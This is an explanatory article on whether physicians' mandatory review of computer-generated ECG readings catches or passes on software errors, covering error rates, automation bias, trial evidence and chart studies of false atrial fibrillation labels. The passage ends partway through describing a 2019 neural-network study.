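# Does mandatory human review catch machine errors or pass them on? The evidence from computerized ECG reading

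## What is an overread, and why is one required?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to look for heart attacks, abnormal rhythms and many other conditions. Computer interpretation of ECGs began in the 1950s, and most ECG machines now print a diagnosis on the page before a physician has looked at it. *The Computerized ECG* (Smulyan, 2018) puts the number of these machine readings at more than 100 million a year in the United States. Professional bodies require a physician to review them. In this review, which cardiologists call an overread, the physician confirms or changes the machine's reading.

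The overread exists because the software makes mistakes. It helps only if the physician notices them, and a physician who has just read the software's wrong diagnosis may believe it. Hospitals have used overreads for decades, which makes ECG reading one of the longest-running cases of routine human sign-off on machine output.

### What an ECG shows

A standard ECG lasts about ten seconds and shows the heart from 12 viewpoints, called leads. Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of marks. The P wave, a small bump, appears as the upper chambers (the atria) activate. The QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike, follows as the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate. The T wave appears as the ventricles recover.

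The stretches between these marks matter too. The PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, is the time the signal takes to pass from the atria to the ventricles. The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, is normally close to flat. If it is raised or lowered, that can mean part of the heart muscle is short of blood. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. Some drugs lengthen it, and Primary Care Notebook's *Computer-assisted ECG interpretation* warns that this may raise the risk of serious rhythm disturbances.

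In sinus rhythm, the normal heart rhythm, a P wave comes before every QRS complex. In atrial fibrillation, a fine ripple replaces the P waves, and the QRS complexes arrive at irregular intervals. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke, and physicians often treat it with blood thinners, so a missed case and a false diagnosis can both do harm.

### How the software gets from a signal to a diagnosis

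Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007), in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, divide the process into five steps:

1. The machine samples the voltage in each lead and filters out noise from breathing, muscles and power lines.
2. The software finds the heartbeats, separates the typical ones from the odd ones, and combines the typical ones into a single average or median beat for each lead.
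3. It locates the start and end of each wave.
4. It measures the heights of the waves and the lengths of the intervals.
5. It applies diagnostic criteria to these measurements and prints the statements that fit.

The criteria in the last step were originally threshold rules arranged in a decision tree. One example is the diagnosis of complete atrioventricular block, in which signals from the atria fail to reach the ventricles. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (Katoh, Yashima and colleagues, 2021) explains that the software has to detect the P waves and the QRS complexes, measure the spacing of each, and establish that the two have no fixed relation. With thresholds, a tiny change in a measurement can switch a diagnosis on or off, so later programs used statistical methods, which derive a probability or a score from a database of documented cases.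 These give more repeatable results, although many still end in a cut-off. Threshold rules are still used, for example in the software in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform*, which feeds heart rate, intervals, ST deviation and similar measurements into a rule-based engine.

Each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake can affect the printed statement. If a technician places two of the chest electrodes too high, the recording can show false signs of an old heart attack, which the software will measure correctly. Ordinary signal processing can't reliably detect pacemaker pulses because they generally last less than half a millisecond. P waves are small and sometimes flat, and Katoh and colleagues consider recognizing them a primary factor in diagnostic accuracy. They also suspect that developers sometimes deliberately set the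 criteria a little wide, since a missed heart attack is worse than a false alarm.

Manufacturers keep much of the detail of their algorithms private, so the overreading physician gets a tracing, a few measurements and a conclusion, but no explanation of how the software reached that conclusion.

### Two checks under one name

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain. A technician records an ECG, and the machine immediately prints its reading. The American Heart Association recommends that a physician interpret the ECG of any adult with chest pain within 10 minutes (noted in Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023, *Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG*). The emergency physician looks at the ECG and the machine's reading, then decides whether to call the team that opens blocked arteries, wait for blood tests, or look for another cause.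 This physician, who ordered the ECG and acts on it, is the primary reader. The primary reader can ask the patient where the pain is and when it started.

The recording also goes to a central system. Later, sometimes hours later, the overreading cardiologist opens it there, compares the tracing with the machine's draft, edits the text or leaves it alone, and signs the official report. *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs* (De Bie, Martignani and colleagues, 2020) reports that electronic workflows have separated the recording of ECGs from their central assessment, often with delays before a confirmed report is available. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) found that a small number of physicians read the vast majority of the ECGs at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles.

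The primary reader and the cardiologist both perform an overread, but their jobs differ. The primary reader knows the patient and can still prevent a wrong treatment, but may have little training in ECGs. The cardiologist has that training, but often has never met the patient and may sign the report after the important decisions have been made. A mistake by the cardiologist can still do harm, because the signed report stays in the record and later physicians compare new ECGs with it. The division was less sharp at the Mayo Clinic, where the cardiologists who completed the final readings had access to the patients' clinical information (Kashou, Mulpuru and colleagues, 2021, *An artificial intelligence–enabled ECG algorithm for comprehensive ECG interpretation*).

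De Bie and colleagues add that less experienced physicians increasingly interpret ECGs themselves and rely more on the machine reading, which the manufacturers did not intend. These physicians make the first check of the machine reading, and it may be the only check made in time to affect the patient's care.

### How often the machine is wrong

Published error rates range from about 2% to about 39% of ECGs. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, found the highest rate when they tested one machine on adults with various cardiovascular complaints. Katoh and colleagues found the lowest in ECGs from routine medical check-ups in Japan. Poon, Okin and Kligfield (2005), in *Diagnostic performance of a computer-based ECG rhythm algorithm*, and Shah and Rubin (2007), in *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac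 rhythm*, studied only rhythm statements and found rates in between. Each study scored the machine's readings against its own reference standard.

| Study | Sample | What counted as an error | Reference standard | Machine readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katoh and colleagues | 50,000 consecutive check-up ECGs | Any inappropriate diagnosis | Overreads of the check-up ECGs | 2.2% |
| Shah and Rubin | 2,112 randomly selected ECGs | Wrong rhythm | Two expert overreaders | 12.0% |
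| Poon and colleagues | 4,297 consecutive ECGs at a university hospital | Rhythm statement needing revision | One of two cardiologists; the second reviewed only disagreements with the machine | 13.2% |
| Kraik and colleagues | 526 patients, one device | Any wrong or missing finding | Trained students, then two cardiologists who did not see the machine reading | 39.5% |

*Common errors in computer electrocardiogram interpretation* (Guglin and Thatai, 2006) reports an error rate in the same range: 206 wrong readings out of 2,072, or 9.9%, according to a summary by Kraik and colleagues. In the same study, 11 of the 19 ECGs that the computer labeled as acute heart attacks were false alarms.

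Much of the variation in error rates comes from differences between patients. Shah and Rubin found that the software was right on 95.0% of ECGs in sinus rhythm but on only 53.5% of the others, which made up about 17% of their sample. At those accuracies, the software would make errors on about 6% of ECGs in a population with 2% non-sinus rhythms and on about 22% in a cardiac ward with 40%. Pacemakers also raise the error rate. Poon and colleagues' rate falls from 13.2% to 7.8% without the pacemaker patients, because 258 of the 343 ECGs from those patients needed revision, according to a statement by the hospital, NewYork-Presbyterian (2005). In Kraik and colleagues' sample, the machine was wrong for 32% of patients under 60 and 46% of those aged 60 or over.

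The definition of an error matters at least as much. Kashou and colleagues asked three heart-rhythm specialists to grade the machine readings of 500 ECGs without telling them which readings came from the machine. On average the specialists wanted major edits to 13.5% of the readings, but they wanted some edit, major or minor, to 36.1%. So the same program on the same ECGs has an error rate of 13.5% or 36.1%, depending on whether small faults count. Kraik and colleagues counted faults in things like the heart's electrical axis along with missed heart disease, which probably explains part of their high figure. (Their figures also have loose ends. The right and wrong readings add up to 527 for 526 patients, and they sort only 193 of the 208 wrong readings by type.)

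The programs also differ in accuracy. De Bie, who worked for a manufacturer, and colleagues played 2,123 ECGs into seven companies' machines. The programs missed between 2.7% and 9.9% of cases of atrial fibrillation and the related rhythm atrial flutter, and they wrongly gave one of these labels to between 0.7% and 4.4% of the other ECGs.

The reference standard also affects what a study can show about whether overreads work. In Poon and colleagues' study, if the first cardiologist accepted a wrong machine statement, the ECG never reached the second cardiologist and the study counted the machine reading as correct. Their 13.2% is therefore better understood as the share of readings that an overreader changed, and the true error rate may be higher. Kraik and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the machine reading from their cardiologists.

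Even a blinded expert is an imperfect standard. The three specialists in Kashou and colleagues' study disagreed about how many machine readings had major errors, with rates of 9.4%, 14.4% and 16.6%. They also wanted major edits to 6.0% of the final readings that cardiologists had already signed, so a signature does not guarantee a correct report. These rates could be too low, because the study counted 205 ECGs as correct without review after the machine, a newer AI program and the signing cardiologist had all given identical readings.

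The machine's error rate varies, but about one in eight rhythm statements seems a fair estimate for a hospital population. The machine does far worse on abnormal rhythms and pacemakers, and its errors are concentrated in the patients who most need a correct reading.

### Who requires the overread, and in what words

The main American requirement is in a 2007 joint statement from the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and the Heart Rhythm Society. In it, Kligfield and colleagues describe computer interpretation as an "adjunct" to the human reader and write that "all computer-based reports require physician overreading". The rule has no exception for ECGs that the machine labels normal.

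Most of the committee's evidence compared software with specialists. A European group had tested 15 programs on documented cases of past heart attack and thickened heart muscle, diagnoses that depend on exact measurement, which should favor a computer. The median program classified 91.3% of the ECGs correctly, compared with 96.0% for the median cardiologist. The committee also cited a review of 13 reports, which found that programs generally did worse than expert readers but could help less expert readers do better. This is good evidence that cardiologists read ECGs better than software does, but it doesn't establish how well they correct the software when its answer is already on the page.

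Ten years later, Schläpfer and Wellens (2017) reviewed the field in *Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms* and concluded that overreading and confirmation "by an experienced ECG reader are essential". This is stricter than the 2007 rule, which asks only for a physician. As a rough measure of experience, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association ask for 500 supervised readings in training and 100 a year afterwards, according to *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL*. Schläpfer and Wellens worried about inexperienced physicians who order an ECG and accept the machine's diagnosis uncritically. But those physicians are the primary readers, and an experienced reader usually sees the ECG only at the second check. Unless that check is quick, it comes too late to stop them from acting on a wrong diagnosis.

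Neither formula makes clear whether the physician must read the ECG independently or only sign the machine's reading. The 2007 recommendation sets no minimum reading time and does not require the physician to study the tracing before looking at the machine's statements or to repeat the machine's measurements. It comes closest to requiring an independent reading on one narrow point, that trained observers should compare a patient's successive ECGs themselves, whether or not the program provides a comparison. Kligfield, who was also the senior author of Poon and colleagues' study, described overreading in the hospital's statement as a check "to verify or correct" the machine's rhythm diagnosis. A physician can verify a diagnosis by working it out independently or by glancing at the tracing and finding nothing that contradicts the printed one.

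The teaching guide *Computerized ECG Interpretations* (2016) advises less experienced readers to cover the machine reading, interpret the tracing themselves and only then compare the two, because it is "all too easy to be biased by what the computer says". It says experts use the machine reading to save time and to avoid overlooking things when they have many ECGs to read. A cardiologist who reads every tracing from scratch saves little time, but one who starts from the machine's draft is no longer giving an independent opinion. The signed report looks the same either way, so when Chiu and colleagues classed a report as "unchanged", they could tell that the physician had left the text alone, but not whether the physician had reached the same diagnosis independently.

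### Automation bias, commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Primary Care Notebook recommends quickly checking the machine's work by estimating the PR interval and QRS duration by eye and comparing them with the printed values, since a wrong QRS duration probably means a wrong interpretation. A physician who would normally make these estimates but skips them because the printout already shows numbers and a diagnosis is showing automation bias. Skipping them often does no harm, because the machine is usually right.

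When the machine is wrong, the bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is accepting a false statement from the machine. Katoh and colleagues describe a healthy 37-year-old man with no symptoms whose ECG at an employment check-up carried the printed diagnosis "acute myocardial infarction, anterior wall", a heart attack in progress. A harmless variation in his ST segment probably caused the misdiagnosis. A physician who believed the printout and sent him to hospital as an emergency would make a commission error.

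A reader makes an omission error by missing a real finding because the machine did not report it. Katoh and colleagues describe a 71-year-old man whose check-up ECG plainly showed atrial fibrillation. The software read it as sinus rhythm with a mild conduction delay, and the check-up resulted in a follow-up in one year. If the reader overlooked the fibrillation because the printout did not mention it, that was an omission error. If the reader also accepted the conduction delay, that was a commission error. We cannot tell from the case report how much the machine contributed to these errors, because nobody recorded how the reader would have interpreted the ECG without the printout.

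## How can an inherited error be told from one the reader would have made anyway?

Most hospital records, like the case report of the 71-year-old man, don't show why a physician agreed with a wrong machine diagnosis. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a study of primary care in one Swedish region, found 36 cases in which the physician had left a false machine diagnosis uncorrected. The patient records can't show whether each physician believed the machine or reached the same wrong diagnosis independently from a messy, irregular tracing.

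An inherited error is a wrong final reading that the reader would not have given without seeing the machine's. A shared error is a wrong reading that the reader would have given unaided, because the case misleads both human and machine. The two look identical in a signed report but have different remedies. Hiding the machine reading until the physician has studied the tracing could prevent an inherited error but not a shared one, which requires a better reader or another kind of test.

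An inherited error can replace a different error instead of a correct reading. For example, a physician might misread sinus rhythm with a lot of electrical noise as atrial flutter when reading alone, but as atrial fibrillation after seeing that diagnosis on the printout. The number of inherited errors can therefore be larger than the number of correct readings lost because of the machine.

### Readers who do not see the machine's answer

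To separate the two kinds of error, researchers need comparable readers who interpret the same ECGs without seeing the machine's reading. The rate at which they make the machine's mistake is an estimate of how often readers would have made it anyway. If readers who see the printout make that mistake more often, the excess is inherited.

Many studies lack a comparison group. In *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL*, physicians from four hospitals had five minutes to read an ECG that the computer had labeled normal, although one lead showed an upside-down T wave. Every participant got the same ECG and case description. The design can show how many physicians overlooked the T wave, but not whether the label "normal" contributed.

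The ECGs that the software misreads may be harder to read, so readers might do worse on them even without seeing the software's interpretation. Comparing readers' accuracy on these ECGs with their accuracy on ones the software got right therefore does not separate inherited errors from those the readers would have made anyway.

Even with a proper comparison group, the subtraction gives only a minimum count of inherited errors. A reader who would have made the mistake alone may see it in the machine reading, find it implausible and look again. Each reader who corrects the mistake this way cancels out one inherited error in the totals. Researchers can avoid this by asking each reader for an unaided interpretation first, then showing the machine reading and allowing changes, which reveals individual switches from right to wrong. But this design probably undercounts inherited errors too, because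 it makes everyone study the tracing before seeing the machine's answer, a step that people with automation bias tend to skip.

### The arithmetic of an overread

The share of final readings that are wrong depends on three quantities:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

Here e is the machine's error rate, c is the correction rate, or the share of wrong machine readings that the human reader corrects, and s is the share of correct machine readings that the reader changes to something wrong. The first term represents machine errors that remain after the overread, and the second represents errors that the overread adds.

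In an invented example, a machine reads 1,000 ECGs and gets 100 wrong (e = 10%). The reader corrects 70 of those errors (c = 70%) and leaves 30, but also introduces errors into 18 of the 900 correct readings (s = 2%). That leaves 48 wrong reports, so the overread has roughly halved the error rate, from 10% to 4.8%.

Suppose the same reader overreads 1,000 ECGs from healthy people, and the machine is wrong on only 2% of them, close to the rate that Katoh and colleagues found in Japanese check-ups. The reader corrects 14 of the 20 machine errors but wrongly changes about 20 of the 980 correct readings, so the number of wrong reports rises from 20 to about 26. With these values of c and s, the overread adds more errors than it removes whenever the machine's error rate is below about 2.8%. Real readers may change fewer reports when nearly all their patients are healthy, and wrongly changing a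 correct reading may matter less than missing a heart attack. Still, a high correction rate does not guarantee that a review improves the reports.

The formula does not separate inherited errors from shared ones, because both are among the 30 that the reader left uncorrected. Suppose comparable readers, given the same 100 difficult ECGs without a printout, make the machine's mistake on 20 of them. Then about 20 of the 30 uncorrected errors are shared and at least 10 are inherited. Removing the printout would prevent those 10. It could also cause new errors among the other 900 ECGs, where a correct machine reading sometimes saves a reader from a mistake. To learn whether the printout helps overall, researchers must measure both effects in the same readers.

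### The trial by Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti did this in a trial published in 2003 as *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*. They gave 23 ECGs to 30 internal medicine residents, who are qualified doctors still in specialist training. In this crossover trial, every resident worked both with and without machine readings, in random order. Each resident's results could therefore be compared across the two conditions, and the random order kept practice from favoring either one. Graders who did not know whether a resident had seen the machine reading scored each interpretation against the findings cardiologists had identified in that ECG.

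| What the graders measured | Machine reading hidden | Machine reading shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all findings | 48.9% | 55.4% |
| Correct, where the machine was right | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Correct, where the machine was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |
| Agreement with the wrong machine reading | 34.6% | 67.7% |

Correct machine readings raised residents' accuracy by 15.0 percentage points. Wrong ones lowered it by 8.4 points, but that drop could be chance (p = 0.131). Wrong readings had a much clearer effect on agreement. Residents agreed with a wrong machine reading 67.7% of the time when they could see it, and reached the same wrong reading 34.6% of the time when they could not.

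With the machine's wrong reading hidden, residents still made the same error 34.6% of the time. Subtracting that from the 67.7% who agreed when they had the printout leaves 33.1 points, so about half (49%) of the residents' acceptances of wrong readings were inherited and the rest would have happened anyway. An auditor who saw only the residents with printouts would have blamed the machine for about twice as many errors as it caused. The estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the 34.6% ran from 23.8% to 47.3%, and varying that figure alone across its range puts the inherited share anywhere from 30% to 65%.

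Subtracting the 8.4-point loss in accuracy from the 33.1-point rise in agreement with the error does not show how often residents harmlessly swapped one wrong answer for another. With the printout shown, 48.3% correct and 67.7% in agreement with the error add up to 116%, so the two percentages cannot be shares of the same total. Presumably a resident could name a true finding and accept a false one on the same ECG.

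#### How often the advice has to be right

If a fraction p of the machine's advice is correct, showing it to residents produces an average gain of 15.0p and an average loss of 8.4(1 − p). These are equal when p = 8.4 / 23.4, or about 36%. By this estimate, residents would do better with the machine reading than without it whenever p is above 36%, even if the machine were wrong more often than right.

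The break-even point depends heavily on the 8.4-point loss from wrong advice, which is the least certain number in the trial. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for that loss of roughly −2.5 to 19 points. If wrong advice does no harm on average, the break-even point is zero, because any correct advice is a net gain. If the loss is 19 points, the advice has to be right about 56% of the time. Hospital software gets about seven in eight rhythm statements right, which is well above that. But Shah and Rubin found it right on only 53.5% of ECGs with a rhythm other than sinus, and for those ECGs the trial is too imprecise to show whether residents are better off seeing the printout.

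Without the machine reading, the residents identified 53.1% of the findings in one subset and 56.7% in the other, but only 48.9% overall. An average of two groups cannot be lower than both, so the residents must have done worse on other findings, which Tsai and colleagues classed neither as ones the machine got right nor as ones it got wrong. These findings must make up at least about 8% of the total, and more if the residents identified any of them. They may be findings that the machine left out without stating anything false, or they may come from ECGs with partly correct readings.

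If they are omissions, the break-even calculation leaves out one kind of machine error. A reader may search less carefully when the printout doesn't mention a finding, and the advice would then have to be right more than 36% of the time to break even. The residents' overall improvement with the printout, from 48.9% to 55.4% on these 23 ECGs, is safer to rely on because it includes every finding.

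*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that directly measured the effect of missing warnings, using software that flags dangerous prescriptions. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did with no software. Correct advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. If both changes are relative to the same unaided error rate, the software would have to be right about 60% of the time to prevent as many errors as it caused. The 36% from the ECG trial clearly does not apply to human behavior in every setting.

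#### Better than the resident, or better than the machine?

The break-even point concerns whether residents read better with the printout than without it. But an overread is meant to improve on the machine's draft, and the trial is less encouraging about that. When the machine was right and the residents could see its answer, they still got 31.9% of the findings wrong. If s were really that high, an overread by these residents would introduce far more errors into the machine's readings than it corrected.

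Part of this probably comes from the task, because the graders checked each interpretation against a list and a resident lost credit for any finding they didn't mention. In a hospital overread, a correct machine statement stays in the report unless somebody deletes it, so s should be much lower. The trial is better evidence on how machine readings influence people than on how well people edit them.

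### Errors that people and software have in common

A shared error rate of about a third would be surprising if humans and software erred for unrelated reasons. *Computer-based rhythm diagnosis and its possible influence on nonexpert electrocardiogram readers* (Hakacova et al., 2012) measured how much their errors overlap. Three clinicians who were not ECG experts and two automated systems read the same 500 ECGs, and two senior experts supplied the reference standard. The clinicians and the systems did not differ significantly in average accuracy.

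The researchers then checked what the software would have offered on the ECGs whose rhythm a clinician had misread. One system was right in 28% of these cases (± 10 points) and the other in 25% (± 11 points). If the software's errors were unrelated to the clinicians' errors, both systems should have done about as well on these ECGs as on any others. In Shah and Rubin's sample, that would have been a correct rhythm 88% of the time.

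Even a clinician who knew exactly when to trust the software could have used it to correct only about a quarter of their own rhythm errors, which limits its value as a safety net. Uncorrected machine errors are also weaker evidence of automation bias, because a reader who leaves one in place may well have misread that ECG without the software.

The three-quarters figure is an upper limit on strictly shared error, because the clinician and the program may have given different wrong answers. If a clinician suspects one wrong rhythm and the printout gives another, the disagreement might prompt a second look. It might also lead the clinician to adopt the program's wrong answer, which would count as an inherited error.

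Real software errs mostly on cases that are also hard for people, but in some experiments the researchers make up the machine's mistakes. Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, deliberately attached wrong diagnoses to half of the ECGs in one phase of a 9,000-reading experiment in Brno, which also had a phase with no machine readings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a similar experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. An invented mistake can fall on an easy case that an unaided reader would get right. Such experiments are good at showing that people follow wrong advice, but they probably exaggerate how many of the errors made in practice are inherited from the machine.

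### The same reading, a different treatment

The errors discussed so far were wrong interpretations. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, also asked what readers would do for the patient. At teaching conferences, they gave 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine a short case of a woman with chest pain. Each resident took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts showed her ECG with no machine reading, and others showed the same ECG with a false machine reading.

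According to *Article review* (2010), a blog summary of the trial, the false reading suggested "inferior injury or acute infarct" and was followed by "ACUTE MI" (myocardial infarction), printed twice between rows of asterisks. The residents had to classify the ECG as diagnostic of a blocked blood supply (ischemia or infarct), nondiagnostic or normal. They also had to choose between urgent revascularization (opening or bypassing a blocked artery) and two levels of drug treatment. The patient had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and the right answers were "nondiagnostic" and the minimal drug treatment.

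The false reading had no significant effect on how the residents classified the ECG (p = 0.62). Across both groups, 48 of the 105 residents wrongly thought it was diagnostic, and those without a printout made this mistake at a similar rate to those with the false one. An auditor who saw only the residents with the false printout would have found many of them agreeing with the machine, and could easily have mistaken this for automation bias.

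Their treatment choices did differ. Of the residents without a machine reading, 10% chose urgent revascularization, compared with 30% of those with the false one (p = 0.01). By the same subtraction as before, about two-thirds of the recommendations for revascularization in the misled group were inherited. Among the 48 residents who had misread the ECG, 25% of those without the false reading chose revascularization, compared with 54% of those with it (p = 0.048).

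One possible reason the printout changed the treatment but not the readings is that the three categories were coarse. A resident already leaning towards ischemia could become more certain of it, or move from a vague suspicion to a definite heart attack, and still tick the same box. A confident machine reading may have been enough to make a resident who suspected ischemia send the patient for a procedure immediately. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect on the readings. With roughly 50 residents in a group, it could easily have missed a real difference of ten points.

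Southern and Arnsten used a single ECG, and the residents made their choices on paper, so the size of the effect could be quite different for another patient or a less alarming printout. But their main warning holds up that studies comparing only interpretations will underestimate the harm from wrong machine readings. An audit of signed reports has this limitation, because a report contains the diagnosis but not the physician's confidence in it or the treatment that followed. This matters most for primary readers, who treat the patient.

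### Reference standards that hide errors

Every number in this section depends on knowing the correct reading of each ECG. The usual reference standard in ECG research is a consensus of expert readers, according to *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review of studies on physician and computer readings. If those experts saw the machine reading first, they may have inherited some of its errors, which the study would then count as correct diagnoses.

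In the invented example, the machine got 100 of the 1,000 ECGs wrong. The reader corrected 70 of those errors but also changed 18 correct readings to wrong ones. A researcher who took the signed reports as the truth would miss the 30 uncorrected errors, because the machine and the report agree on them, and would count the 18 wrong changes as corrections. The researcher would find 88 machine errors, all of them corrected, and report a correction rate of 100% when the real rate is 70%.

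In Poon and colleagues' arrangement, which NewYork-Presbyterian called the gold standard, a second expert reviews only the ECGs on which the first reader and the machine disagree. In the example, the second expert would look at 88 ECGs and could recognize the 18 that the first reader had wrongly changed, but would never see the 30 machine errors that the first reader had accepted. The machine's error rate would come out as 7% instead of 10%, and the correction rate would still come out as 100%. If the first cardiologist in Poon and colleagues' study accepted three in ten machine errors, the machine's true error rate was about 19%, not the reported 13.2%. Nobody knows how many machine errors the cardiologist accepted, because finding out would require a fresh reading of the ECGs on which the cardiologist and the machine agreed.

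The distortion is greatest for inherited errors. These happen because the reader accepted the machine's wrong answer, so a standard that treats agreement between the two as proof of a correct reading misses all of them. A researcher using such a standard could conclude that the overread works perfectly.

Experts who read every ECG without seeing the machine's answer can expose inherited errors. They are less reliable at detecting errors the first physician would have made anyway, because a tracing that misleads both the software and that physician may also mislead the experts. A test that doesn't rely on the ECG can avoid this problem. For the woman in Southern and Arnsten's trial, physicians passed a thin tube into the heart's arteries and found them normal, which agreement among ECG readers could not have established. But physicians do this only when they already suspect something is wrong,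 so a study that relied on it would leave out most of the patients whose ECGs everyone had called normal.

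## How many machine errors do readers correct in everyday practice?

In everyday practice, physicians correct between half and 85% of the false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation that ECG software prints. The main evidence comes from three studies of patients' charts. In each, experts reread the ECGs to find the software's mistakes, and researchers then looked up what the treating physicians had done about them. Unlike the residents in the trials, these physicians were making decisions about real patients.

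*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) studied a hospital in the United States. *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012) used ECGs from a Korean hospital. The third study, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow and colleagues, 2019), is Swedish.

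| | Bogun and colleagues | Bae and colleagues | Lindow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | US hospital | Korean hospital | 31 Swedish primary care centers |
| Software | GE Marquette | Philips | University of Glasgow |
| Reader | Physician who ordered the ECG | Physician who ordered the ECG, sometimes with a repeat machine reading | Primary care physician |
| Reference standard | The researchers' rereading | Two cardiologists | Two experienced readers, plus a third for the ECGs they judged wrong |
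| ECGs examined | 2,298 labeled atrial fibrillation, from 1,085 patients | 10,279 with any label | 988 labeled atrial fibrillation or flutter, one per patient |
| False labels | 442 ECGs, from 382 patients | 98 ECGs | 89 ECGs |
| Denominator for the correction rate | 382 patients | Probably the 98 false labels | 77 patients with a recorded physician reading |
| Corrected | 76% | About 85% | 53% |

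### From 988 Swedish ECGs to 12 patients on blood thinners

The 31 centers in the Swedish study serve about 200,000 people in the region of Kronoberg and recorded 15,799 ECGs in the first half of 2016. Lindow and colleagues included every adult whose printout mentioned atrial fibrillation or flutter, using the first such ECG from each. This gave them 988 patients with an average age of 78.

The experts judged 89 of the 988 labels (9%) to be false. False labels were much more common for flutter (27 of 80) than for fibrillation (62 of 908). In about half of the 89 cases, the patient had extra heartbeats that made the rhythm irregular.

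The researchers found charts for 85 of the 89 patients, and 77 of those contained the physician's own interpretation of the ECG. Physicians had corrected the machine in 41 of these cases and accepted the false diagnosis in 36. Twelve patients started blood thinners that they did not need.

The 36 accepted errors are 47% of the 77 cases with a recorded interpretation but only 40% of all 89 false labels. The 40% figure is right only if the physicians corrected all 12 cases with no recorded interpretation. If they accepted all 12, the figure would be 54% (48 of 89). It seems most reasonable to assume that the 12 cases went much like the rest, which gives 47%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 53% correction rate runs from about 42% to 64%.

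In nine cases the primary care physician asked a cardiologist to look at the ECG, and the cardiologist corrected the machine every time. If these nine are among the 41 corrections, the primary care physicians corrected only 32 of the other 68 errors (47%) on their own. With only nine cases, the cardiologists' true success rate could be as low as two-thirds. The physicians also chose which ECGs to send. A physician who asks for a second opinion probably already doubts the printout, and the cardiologist is then answering a question rather than approving a machine reading.

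The patients' symptoms were of little help to the physicians. About half of the patients with false labels had come for a scheduled routine visit, for instance about blood pressure or diabetes, and only 3% had come because of palpitations. Atrial fibrillation often causes no symptoms, so their absence was no reason to reject the diagnosis. Many of these physicians must have had only the tracing and the printout as evidence.

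The true correction rate may be somewhat lower than 53%, because the experts knew that every ECG in the study had been labeled as fibrillation or flutter. As in Poon and colleagues' study, if the first readers accepted a false label, it counted as correct and the next expert never saw the ECG. Most primary care physicians would probably also have accepted a false label that two experienced readers accepted.

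### The American study, and a misquotation of it

Bogun and colleagues started with 2,298 ECGs that the software had labeled as atrial fibrillation. The label was false on 442 of them, or 19%. Those 442 ECGs came from 382 of the 1,085 patients, so 35% of the patients received at least one false label. The percentage is higher for patients than for ECGs because patients who really had atrial fibrillation tended to have more ECGs in the sample, most of them correctly labeled.

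The correction rate in this study is per patient. The ordering physician failed to correct the false diagnosis in 92 of the 382 patients (24%), and therefore corrected it in the other 76%. Lindow and colleagues describe the 382 as ECGs when they compare this result with their own.

*Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, a 2025 article on automation bias published by the Brazilian Society of Cardiology, makes a larger mistake. It says a 2004 study found that physicians had failed to correct "more than two-thirds" of the tracings wrongly diagnosed as atrial fibrillation, and that a third of the wrong diagnoses led to inappropriate drugs. The description fits Bogun and colleagues' study, but their figures are 24% and 10%, so the article makes human review appear to fail nearly three times as often as it did. For the claim, the article cites a paper on how people monitor reliable automation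 and another on a flight simulation task. It may have reversed the result, since physicians did correct more than two-thirds of the wrong diagnoses.

### How much of the Korean rate is human?

Bae and colleagues had two cardiologists reread all 10,279 ECGs, whatever the machine had concluded. The cardiologists found that the software had correctly identified atrial fibrillation on 840 ECGs, wrongly reported it on 98, and missed it on 119. Of those 217 errors, 17 (7.8%) remained uncorrected, which implies that 92% were corrected.

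That 92% includes errors corrected by a repeat ECG with a new machine reading, as well as those corrected by human readers. If a patient moves during the first recording, for instance, the software may mistake the disturbance for fibrillation and then read a second, cleaner recording correctly. The patient gets the right diagnosis even if no physician noticed the mistake.

The 85% in the table is Lindow and colleagues' figure for the same study. It would fit the study's counts if it covers only the 98 false labels, which would mean that about 15 of the 17 uncorrected errors were false labels and only about two were missed cases of fibrillation. Repeat ECGs might explain why so few missed cases remained, because the software tended to miss fibrillation when the heart was beating fast, and a later recording at a slower rate would have been easier to read. Either way, the Korean figure is probably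 higher than the share of errors physicians catch by themselves.

### An estimate that includes the errors physicians add

A more recent study gives a correction rate between the American and Swedish ones. In *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm* (2019), Smith, Rapin and colleagues started with 24,123 consecutive ECGs that physicians had overread with the help of a conventional program, Veritas. The researchers also ran the ECGs through Cardiologs, a newer program based on a neural network, which learns to recognize patterns from example ECGs. At least one of the two programs diagnosed atrial fibrillation on 858 ECGs, and experts reread a random 500 of those.

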